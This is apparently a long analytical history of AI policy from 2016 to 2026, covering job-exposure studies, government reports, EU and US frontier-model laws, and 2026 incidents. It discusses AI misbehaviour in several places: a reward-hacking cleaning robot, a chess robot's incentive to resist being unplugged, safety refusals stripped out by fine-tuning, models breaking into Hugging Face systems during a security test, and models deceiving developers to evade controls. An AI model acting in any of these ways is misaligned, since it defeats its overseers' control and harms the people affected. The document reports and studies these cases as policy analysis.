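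The American payroll data are good for tracking small groups month by month, but they overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. They showed a gap of 13.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024, while a national survey showed a gap of 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. The gap in the payroll data also depends on how economists treat education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of about 18 points between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs, and allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halved it. Graduates may be doing badly for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists were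 trying to measure.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) disputed the diagnosis that AI was already closing off entry-level jobs. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and that alone could have reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues answered that allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed their result. But they measured that sensitivity with pre-2020 data that mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so the check may miss how higher rates affected office work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues' best evidence that AI is involved is that young workers' losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help with the work, though they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the losses.

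Unlike the Americans, the French economists had a survey of whether firms used AI. About 600 of some 6,000 firms were heavy users. These firms had hired fewer young people than the others since 2022, with no significant fall in total employment. The survey measured AI use only at the start of 2026, after the gap in hiring had opened. Firms that were already cutting junior posts may also have been more inclined to use AI.

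Statistics Canada has a long enough record to see what ordinary fluctuations look like. Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% during the pandemic boom, so the recent fall may not be due to AI. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, noted that tariffs and changes in immigration were affecting the job market at the same time. These may have hurt young people in shops and restaurants enough to hide an effect of AI on young office workers. The lack of a broad effect therefore doesn't rule out a narrower one, and the Banque du Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* found hints that some people in the most exposed occupations were having more trouble finding work.

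None of the three studies shows whether AI has created or destroyed more jobs overall. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, June 2026) concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to tell, because firms had adopted AI too recently and too little.

Recent French figures are more useful for checking which jobs the forecasters of the 2010s thought vulnerable. Frey and Osborne were right about clerks. In the French research, AI agents scored 16,740 work skills by how well generative AI could perform them alone, and accounting staff scored 99 out of 100, according to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*. But Frey and Osborne also expected machines to replace drivers and many construction workers before engineers and scientists. In the French ranking, bricklayers are near the bottom, and in industry, engineers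 and technical managers score 66 while manual workers score 28. The White House had expected more demand for advanced technical skills, but in France, permanent hiring of software developers and computer engineers in their twenties fell by 42% between 2022 and 2026.

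## 2016 to 2021: governments set the distant risks aside

The White House report on jobs was a sequel to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Obama administration had published two months earlier, on October 12, 2016. The earlier report gave the American government's reasons for not acting on fears of superintelligence. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, had drawn on five public workshops and 161 written submissions.

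### The White House argument

The council began by contrasting narrow and general AI. Narrow AI was improving quickly, and the best error rate on ImageNet had fallen to 3.5% by 2015. But decades of attempts to reach general AI by broadening narrow systems had made little progress, and the council agreed with experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

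The council then described Good's intelligence explosion and the fear that people might lose control of their future or die out. The danger it described did not involve consciousness. It did not rule out an explosion but thought one far from certain, because machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after it passed the human level. It concluded that the long-term fears "should have little impact on current policy", because for now the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not they were justified. It thought the best preparation was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and to fund research on more advanced systems and how to manage them.

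The argument that work on present risks also reduces distant ones works well for engineering. In a submission to the White House, Google's laboratory for long-term projects, X, mentioned a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it because both earn the same reward. A more capable system with the same fault would be more dangerous, so research on fixing it helps with both kinds of risk.

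It works less well for institutions. If the fears were justified, a government might want to know who was building the most capable systems, have the power to stop them, and reach agreements with other countries. These measures take years to arrange and would do little about a biased hiring program.

The council's timetable was also shaky. The council cited a survey in which half the AI researchers gave general AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. A researcher who put the chance at 50% by 2040 but only 10% by 2036 would have to think general AI four times as likely to arrive in those last four years as in the previous twenty. Obama told *Wired* magazine that if general AI took three or five decades to appear on the horizon, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. His answer assumed that general AI would approach slowly, which Bostrom disputed.

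The council asked researchers what the warning signs would be. Some expected a single system to handle a widening range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the housework. Others expected one method to replace the many separate ones then in use, or a breakthrough in transfer learning, the ability to apply what a system learned in one task to others. The list of signs was a better guide than the council's dates. One family of neural networks now handles text, pictures and sound, and language models do many tasks that nobody trained them for individually, though robots that can do all the housework have been slower to arrive.

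### The responses

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, had worried about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, it called the result "very promising" and the advice on general AI reasonable.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had told the White House that researchers feared a machine would pursue its programmed goals all too well when those goals were not quite what people intended. He said this worry had little to do with films in which "emergent consciousness" lets machines rebel. He recommended research and advised against broad regulation.

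Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, told the White House that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient, and dismissed them for that reason. His objection applied to the Skynet scenario but not to Soares's argument, which did not depend on machines becoming conscious.

In its submission, AAAI said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and complained about the publicity Bostrom's book had received. But it asked for more regulation than MIRI did on one point. It wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them, and it gave high-speed trading as an example of a dangerous race to decide faster.

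Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, approved of the council's report for a different reason. In *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* (2017), he wrote that it "wisely ignores" the Singularity, since progress on general AI had been disappointing and showed no sign of improving. The council did discuss the subject, however, and advised funding research on it.

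Bundy's criticisms were all about narrow AI. The council recognised that machine-learning programs cannot easily explain their results, but did not discuss what to do about it. This is a problem for a doctor, for example, who is responsible for a diagnosis and cannot simply accept a machine's. The council also said nothing about the personal data that Facebook and Google were collecting. Bundy expected AI to destroy jobs faster than society could adjust, perhaps causing a period of mass unemployment, and doubted that only low-skilled workers would suffer. He wanted the government to teach people the difference between narrow and general AI. All intelligent creatures before AI had general intelligence, so people naturally assume that a machine that plays Go brilliantly could at least drive a car.

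Bill Hibbard, who wrote *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), thought the council had been far too calm. The council had remarked that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing, but Hibbard's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) compared it to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He worried that people would buy intelligence, and expected nothing like *The Terminator*. Human brains are roughly equal, but artificial ones could vary as much as buildings and ships do. If wealth bought a bigger brain and a bigger brain brought more wealth, a few owners would get far ahead, and ordinary people would no longer be able to follow the most important policy discussions.

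Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He accepted that this might help criminals, and proposed that the government search for powerful AI systems around the world as it does for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. His proposed search is a good test of the council's claim that policies would be almost the same whether or not the long-term fears are right. It makes sense if they are, but few people would set up a worldwide search to protect job applicants from bias.

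### Crawford and Calo

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, published an essay in The New York Times called "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She argued that worry about superintelligence distracted people from discrimination by systems already in use, and that the people who voiced this worry most loudly were well-off white men, who had the least to fear from such discrimination.

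Crawford developed the argument with Ryan Calo in *Nature*, in the week the White House report appeared (Crawford and Calo, 2016). Both had helped to organise the White House workshops. They wrote that hospitals, courts and employers were using AI without an agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said the real problem with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

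Crawford and Calo criticised three common responses to concerns about AI. Companies tended to release a system and fix it after complaints, as Google did with its "gorillas" label. Designers consulted future users about their values, but usually assumed that somebody would build the system regardless. Public debate had centred on thought experiments, such as a machine that rules over humanity or a driverless car that must choose whom to kill. Crawford and Calo thought the driverless-car puzzle left out bigger questions, such as whether to spend the money on public transport instead.

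They proposed instead to study a system together with the institutions around it. Their best example was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so its records rarely showed them needing further care, and the program learned to classify them as low risk. Finding the error required knowing how the hospital worked, because testing the program on more records from the same hospital would have repeated the same pattern.

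The example supports Crawford and Calo's method, but it does not show that the long-term worry is a distraction. The program followed patterns in its data instead of doing what the doctors wanted, which is the kind of failure Soares was describing. The two research agendas also shared a paper, on a "red button" for stopping an AI system. Crawford and Calo listed Google's proposal for the button among the steps companies were taking. Bostrom's institute had worked on the same idea with DeepMind, and Bostrom's submission to the White House described it as a way to keep a system from resisting interruption.

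### Calo's roadmap

Calo's 2017 essay was a guide for newcomers to AI policy. He said it raised questions without answering them, and he grouped most of the questions under five headings.

| Area | One of the questions |
|---|---|
| Justice and equity | Which parts of a fair legal process, such as a pardon, should people never hand to a machine? |
| Use of force | What counts as meaningful human control of a weapon? |
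| Safety and certification | How much safer than a human driver must a driverless car be, and safer than which drivers? |
| Privacy and power | What should the law do when AI can work out intimate facts from harmless ones? |
| Taxation and displacement of labour | What replaces income tax if machines do most of the work? |

Other questions applied to all five, such as how governments could hire enough experts, how they could use their own purchases to raise standards, and whether companies should be able to use trade secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Calo wrote that his criterion for including a question, if he had one, was sustained attention from academics and policymakers. So the list shows what people in AI policy were discussing and does not rank dangers by severity.

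The possible end of humanity had also received sustained attention, but Calo discussed it in a separate part called "On the AI Apocalypse". He thought AI posed no such threat "in anything like the foreseeable future". He considered three ways AI might end humanity: a machine wakes up and kills everyone on purpose, a machine kills everyone by accident while pursuing some arbitrary goal, or people use AI to try to kill everyone.

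Calo said that the idea of a machine becoming self-aware had almost no support in computer science. Bostrom, Russell and MIRI agreed, so his argument worked only against the films.

Calo objected that the accidental version, Bostrom's paperclip machine, would have to be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal and advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. But AlphaGo had shown that a system with a simple goal need not be primitive. A stronger form of the objection is that a machine able to outwit people would have to understand them, so it would know that they did not want the Earth turned into paperclips. Bostrom's answer was that it might know this and carry on regardless. Neither argument can settle whether a real system would act on that knowledge, because that depends on how people train it.

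Calo also argued that nothing in research at the time pointed toward fully modelling even a lower mammal's intelligence. This was a poor forecast. In June 2017, a few months before his essay appeared, Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Within six years, programs built on it were writing software and passing professional exams.

Calo's remark that the warnings came almost exclusively from people with no experience in the field was weaker still. He himself named Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook, in a footnote, and added that he had heard established computer scientists voice similar fears. He also thought Bostrom contradicted himself by warning that AI could kill everyone while arguing that we probably live in a computer simulation run by our descendants. But Bostrom's simulation paper concludes only that at least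 one of three things is true, one of which is that civilisations like ours nearly always die out before they can run such simulations.

Calo took deliberate misuse more seriously. He could imagine someone using AI to break into nuclear systems, destabilise markets or incite violence, but thought this was unlikely to lead to human extinction.

Calo's best argument was that policymakers have limited time. He feared that the fascination with Skynet would use it up before they dealt with existing problems. This is an empirical claim, but he gave no figures for how people actually spent their time or money. He also conceded that if there was even a remote chance of catastrophe, "perhaps we should pay some attention". His position was therefore close to that of the White House, which wanted to fund some research on the problem and make policy about other things.

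### Haney's objection

Brian Haney, a recent law graduate who ran a technology company, wrote in *The Perils and Promises of Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that legal scholars were giving regulators "misguided advice" by telling them to concentrate on more immediate harms. He thought this advice was dangerous and considered the threat from general AI an immediate harm itself. He said the threat was nothing like a Terminator robot taking over the world.

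Haney complained that lawyers had written about neural networks that learn from labelled examples and had overlooked deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward. It learns to estimate how much each possible action is worth:

value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the best action available next

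The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. There are usually far too many situations to list, so a neural network estimates the values. A DeepMind system of this type learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen.

This is close to the machine that Omohundro had described, and whether it behaves as he feared depends on γ. Suppose his chess robot receives a reward of 1 for each game. With γ at 0.999, an endless series of games is worth 1,000, so guarding the plug is the better choice, as it was when the robot expected 1,000 more games. With γ at 0.9, the endless series is worth only 10. The robot then gets 9 by ignoring the one-in-ten chance of being unplugged and about 5.9 by giving up five games to guard the plug, so it plays chess. Designers can therefore reduce the incentive to resist by lowering γ, but a robot that discounts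 the future so heavily would be useless for long projects.

Haney was right that most legal scholars had little to say about general AI, but he was careless in describing the views of those he attacked. He quoted Calo as calling general AI the "stuff of graphic novels", but Calo had used the phrase for the path from malicious use to human extinction. He presented McGinnis as the chief representative of scholars who thought the danger was science fiction, although McGinnis had expected strong AI by mid-century and wanted the government to fund work on making it friendly. He also confused free software for training agents with the weapons themselves when he claimed that anyone with internet access could potentially use the world's most sophisticated weapons control systems.

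He argued for urgency by pointing to exponential growth in data, computing power and the world economy, but that growth does not show when general AI will arrive. He was partly right about the method. Companies built the general-purpose models of the 2020s by first training them on enormous amounts of text, then using reinforcement learning to make them more capable.

Haney named three problems for regulators. Strict rules might let China or Russia develop general AI first, a lone researcher might make the breakthrough unnoticed, and people might be unable to control the result. He suggested that a general AI with its creator's values might keep all the others in check, though he admitted that someone would then have to control that AI. Like Goertzel's AI Nanny, it could help with the control problem only after that problem had been solved. The article offered little that a lawmaker could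 put into a bill.

### The official documents

Britain's House of Lords set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Its report, *AI in the UK*, came out in April 2018. The committee wrote in the summary that it had discussed superintelligence but believed the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, objected to this and appealed to the authority of Stephen Hawking, who had died that March.

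The committee thought it too early for a general law on AI and proposed a voluntary code instead. One of the code's principles was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The committee also asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to examine whether liability law was adequate for harm caused by AI. UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn’t turn on us?* (2018) still said the code would help reduce the risk of AI outstripping human intelligence, though the committee had said its concerns lay elsewhere.

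The committee did find that a demanding idea of machine minds had affected one policy. The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon could do that, so a drone that chose its own targets might not count as autonomous. Requiring humanlike understanding made it easier to overlook weapons that were nearly ready. The committee wanted Britain to adopt a definition closer to those of other countries.

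The European Commission gave a similar task to 52 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, who published their *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019), the group's critical concerns included identifying people without their consent, scoring citizens and autonomous weapons, and, in the longer term, artificial consciousness and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group wrote in the draft that its members had found the passage on long-term concerns highly controversial and had not reached agreement.

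The group received more than 500 comments and published the final guidelines on April 8, 2019. It now said only that people should regularly reassess possible long-term concerns because their impact could be so great. It moved the examples to a footnote and remarked there that many people thought them unrealistic. Listing the examples as one item can't have helped, because artificial consciousness and self-improving AI are separate possibilities, and a member who thought conscious machines absurd had a reason to strike out the whole item.

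One of the members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry had watered the document down. He had helped draw up "red lines" for things AI should never do, including scoring citizens and running systems that people could no longer understand or control. He said that industry members had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. By his account, business interests weakened the group's position on both present harms and loss of control.

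The remaining guidelines cover human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted similar principles at the OECD, the first that governments had agreed on internationally. The countries agreed that AI should be fair, explainable, secure and safe. The principles did not mention superintelligence.

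By then such lists were everywhere. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, at the university ETH Zurich, collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and reported in 2019 that 88% of them dated from after 2016. They sorted the contents by principle:

| Principle | Guidelines that included it, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
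| Privacy | 47 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Dignity | 13 |

No principle appeared in all 84 guidelines. More than a third of them came from the United States and Britain, and companies had issued slightly more than government bodies had. Jobin and her colleagues counted principles rather than dangers, so "avoiding harm" could cover anything from a biased score to extinction. But loss of control did not come up often enough to get its own heading.

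Calo had warned in 2017 that companies would prefer ethical standards to law, because nothing happens to a company that changes or disregards its own ethics. The European Commission moved on to law on April 21, 2021, when it proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act, which sorted AI into levels of risk according to its use.

| Level of risk | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Governments scoring citizens; live face recognition by police in public, with exceptions | Banned |
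| High | Screening job applicants; credit scores; predicting reoffending | Checks before sale, good data, records, human oversight |
| Limited | Chatbots; faked videos | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Junk-mail filters; video games | No new duties |

The Commission defined AI broadly enough to include older statistical methods, so a simple weighted sum like COMPAS would have counted as high-risk if used in a European court. A deep neural network in a video game would have been subject to no new requirements. The highest fine was €30 million or 6% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The proposal suited the harms that reporters and researchers had documented since 2013.

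The level of risk depended mainly on a system's intended purpose, so a model built for no particular purpose did not fit any level. The member states and the European Parliament had to add rules for such models before the Act became law in 2024. The Commission did require that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with "a 'stop' button" or something similar. Bostrom's researchers had been studying how to interrupt AI systems because they feared that a system might resist being stopped, but the Commission took for granted that the button would work.

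### Why governments chose the nearer risks

The White House set the distant risks aside because it estimated that they were far off. Evidence that present systems did harm gave officials something definite to respond to, but it did not show that future systems would be safe. Crawford and Calo cited Sweeney's study of advertisements and ProPublica's figures on COMPAS, and *Gender Shades* appeared in time for the European debate. Concern about present harms was older than this evidence. Calo pointed out that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had published a framework for dealing with biased computer systems in 1996, and that a New York Times headline had warned "A Robot Is After Your Job" in 1980.

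Wider use of AI explains more. By 2016 companies were testing driverless cars on public roads and courts were using risk scores, so existing departments had to decide what to do about both. Congress held its first hearing solely on AI that November. Most legislators therefore took up the subject when AI products were already affecting voters.

The choice of participants mattered less than one might expect, because people who feared superintelligence also took part. Crawford and Calo helped run the White House workshops, and people from industry had a lot of influence in the European group. But the White House also held a workshop on safety and control, and Bostrom, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute all sent submissions. They asked mainly for research money, and MIRI advised against broad regulation, as McGinnis had in 2010. Scherer's Act was the main exception. Musk wanted an agency but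 did not say what rules it should make. Critics of present harms, by contrast, could point to particular systems, people those systems had hurt and laws that might apply.

Laws were also difficult to write for systems that did not exist. A statute has to specify whom it binds, what they must do and how a court can tell whether they have done it. For hiring software, American officials already had a rule of thumb for when one group's pass rate was suspiciously low, but nobody had anything comparable for a superintelligence. Governments could sometimes act early, and in 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war. But everybody could describe a blinding laser and agree on what it would do. In 2016 even the people who worried most about general AI could not say what it would be made of, who would build it or what test it should have to pass.

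## 2022 to 2026: loss of control returns to the policy agenda

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that would attempt almost any request. It ran on a language model, a transformer network that learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. OpenAI had then adjusted the model using people's ratings of its answers. Students used it to write essays, programmers used it to look for bugs, and patients described their symptoms to it. Governments could now see roughly what a general system might be made of and how few companies could afford to build one, but nobody had settled what test such a system should have to pass.

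### A model without a purpose

ChatGPT had no single purpose, so it did not fit the risk levels in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. When a student asks it for a poem, the risk is limited, but when a recruiter uses the same model to rank job applicants, the use is high-risk and somebody has to check the training data. The recruiter cannot do so because only OpenAI has the data, and OpenAI may not know that the recruiter is using its model.

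Amazon's team in Edinburgh chose the CVs, the task and the tests for its own hiring tool, so a regulator would have known whom to ask. With a language model, different firms make those choices, and thousands of them may build on one model and inherit its faults. Officials also struggle to write a rule for each use when even the developer cannot list the uses. In their 2024 law review article *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin give the example of chess, which ChatGPT turned out to play well although OpenAI had trained it as a language model.

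### One sentence about extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories, in an open letter, to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Musk, Russell and Bengio signed the letter, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a letter.

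More than 100 professors of AI signed the statement, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto team had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. So did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, although the AAAI panel they chaired in 2009 had doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. They may still have thought a catastrophe unlikely, since an unlikely disaster can deserve priority.

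The sentence gives no probability, cause or remedy, so a biologist worried about engineered viruses and a computer scientist worried about losing control of machines could both sign it. A signature is therefore poor evidence of which danger the signatory had in mind. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, objected that some of the people warning about AI had invested billions of dollars in the companies building it.

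The investor Marc Andreessen replied a week later in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He joked that no newspaper story about AI panic was complete without a red-eyed robot from the *Terminator* films, and argued that AI would no more come alive than a toaster would. This argument was no stronger against the signatories than the US Chamber of Commerce's similar one had been against Soares in 2016.

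### From Bletchley to Paris

British prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted a summit of governments and companies at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It mentioned problems of control as well as bias and privacy. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test models, and the participants commissioned the scientific review, led by Bengio, that became the *International AI Safety Report*. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

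France called the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June. Governments mostly wanted investment and protection against threats to national security, and bias, one of the concerns of 2018, received less attention along with safety.

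### Laws for the largest models

Legislators kept working on both kinds of risk while the summits changed their names. The EU agreed on its AI Act in December 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had tried to limit the rules on general-purpose models to a voluntary code. The Act still sorts uses of AI by level of risk, but it also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control among four risks they must always assess. The others are chemical,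 biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

The Act's duties for models took effect in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due a year later, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to apply the rules to those uses from December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028. The part of the Act aimed at the harms of the 2010s will therefore take effect more than two years after the part written in response to ChatGPT. Colorado postponed and replaced its law against biased decisions in the same period. Rules on hiring software may have met more resistance than rules on the largest models because they affect many ordinary businesses rather than a few technology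 companies.

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut a model down. He objected that the bill selected models by size and ignored where people used them, so it would cover a large model doing harmless work but not a small one making critical decisions. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by size but requires much less of their developers. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers.

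SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The ways it lists for a model to contribute to a catastrophe include evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A court could apply these provisions without asking whether the model is conscious.

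New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. According to *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children* (Stieber, 2026), larger AI companies must publish safety protocols and report within 72 hours any incident of critical harm or evidence that the risk of such harm has increased.

| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
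| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Developers of models above 10^26, with most duties for firms earning over $500 million a year | Larger developers of frontier models |
| Main duty | Test for serious risks and reduce them | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish safety protocols |
| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
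| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. A $1 million fine would equal about half an hour of that company's revenue, so the American laws depend mainly on publicity. They let officials and reporters hold a company to its own written promises.

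### Regulating the model or its uses

In May 2023 Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, asked a Senate committee to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The argument for this approach is strong where a use is well defined. A hospital regulator knows what a wrong dose does, and can judge a dosing program without considering how much computation went into it. A rule based on a model's size may also burden a company whose large model only translates menus.

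Arbel and colleagues thought following IBM's advice would be a grave mistake. They argued that passing a separate law for each harm would take too long and leave gaps, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that many risks are part of the technology itself. They also argued that developers cannot control what people do with a model after its release. They opened with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which researchers took a model that Meta had trained to refuse dangerous requests and removed the refusals with about $200 of further training. The altered model gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues acknowledged that getting such advice is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

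They proposed government approval before release, as for other useful but dangerous technologies, such as nuclear reactors. They thought the strictest rules, including bans, suited systems that improve themselves, models that anyone can download and AI connected to a wide range of physical tools. They also thought lawmakers did not have to choose between present harms and long-term risks, because approval could deal with both.

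The influenza experiment better supports a rule on publishing models than one on training them, since Meta had already built in safeguards and the trouble began because other people could change the model. The claim that harms are inherent in the technology holds better for some harms than for others. Arbel and his colleagues wrote that sorting people by historical data inherently leads to discrimination, but Microsoft's improved face-analysis program showed that a company can sometimes remove most of a bias. Their claim is much stronger for privacy, since a model that can infer secrets from harmless facts can do so wherever people use it. Requiring approval could protect jobs only if the regulator were willing to reject a system for being too useful.

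Some critics questioned the form of these laws more than their target. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, published in 2023, studied a method that American and European lawmakers were both adopting, in which companies assess the risks of a system, reduce them and then use it. She called the method's built-in problems its "policy baggage". The method assumes that somebody will use the technology, so it rarely leads to a decision against using it. It works best for things people can measure, such as the amount of a chemical in food, and badly for fairness. Engineers end up making political choices that look technical. For example, regulators who had only animal studies of carcinogens converted the results to humans with a factor of one hundred, which was based more on intuition than on science.

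Her other objection was that risk regulation usually does not compensate the people it fails to protect. Lawsuits compensate victims and also show regulators what went wrong, and without them the rules can become outdated. The state frontier laws have this weakness, which the Future of Life Institute's 2026 liability bill would partly correct.

Kaminski distinguished this light version from the precautionary approach that American law already takes to new medicines and nuclear reactors. She thought risk regulation might suit catastrophes because it acts beforehand, but that nobody can measure a danger they have not thought of. SB 53 relies on each developer to identify the dangers and write its own framework. This is a sensible way to collect information while officials know less than the companies, but it would be a poor way to stop a company that had underestimated the dangers of its own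 model.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a security test, two of its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Anthropic reported intrusions by its own models days later. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, so a developer would usually not have to report a break-in that physically hurts nobody unless the model had deceived the developer. The reporting duty therefore leaves out many incidents that could give early warning of a catastrophe.

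The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 people in the industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Washington at the end of July to support a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and urged governments to make international coordination a top priority.

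Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote on X that the two firms were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to ANI's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

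Researchers had left AI companies with warnings before, but Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed. One of them, the safety executive Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, although he considered the risk from current models low. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to ensure that a system smarter than people would obey them.

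Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, with no past cases to check it against. Sceptics have long suspected that companies use such warnings to advertise their products, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. That suspicion is more plausible for an executive's speech than for Coxon's resignation, which is good evidence that he was sincere but no evidence that he was right. The statement about the missing plan deserves more weight than the percentage, because a safety executive is in a position to know whether his company has one.

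Coxon and Anthropic agreed that the race was part of the problem. Each company might prefer that everybody slow down, but a company that slows alone loses customers and may leave the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic had given this reason in February when it removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Companies had made a similar promise in Seoul less than two years earlier. Such promises are weakest in the situation they were meant for, because a company can withdraw them when they become expensive.

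On September 14, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," according to the Associated Press. Nine days later, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes its terms. The Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop all work on models above 10^25 calculations until the department had staff and safety rules. Some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The Act would also permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or that can act in ways that could destroy or disempower humanity.

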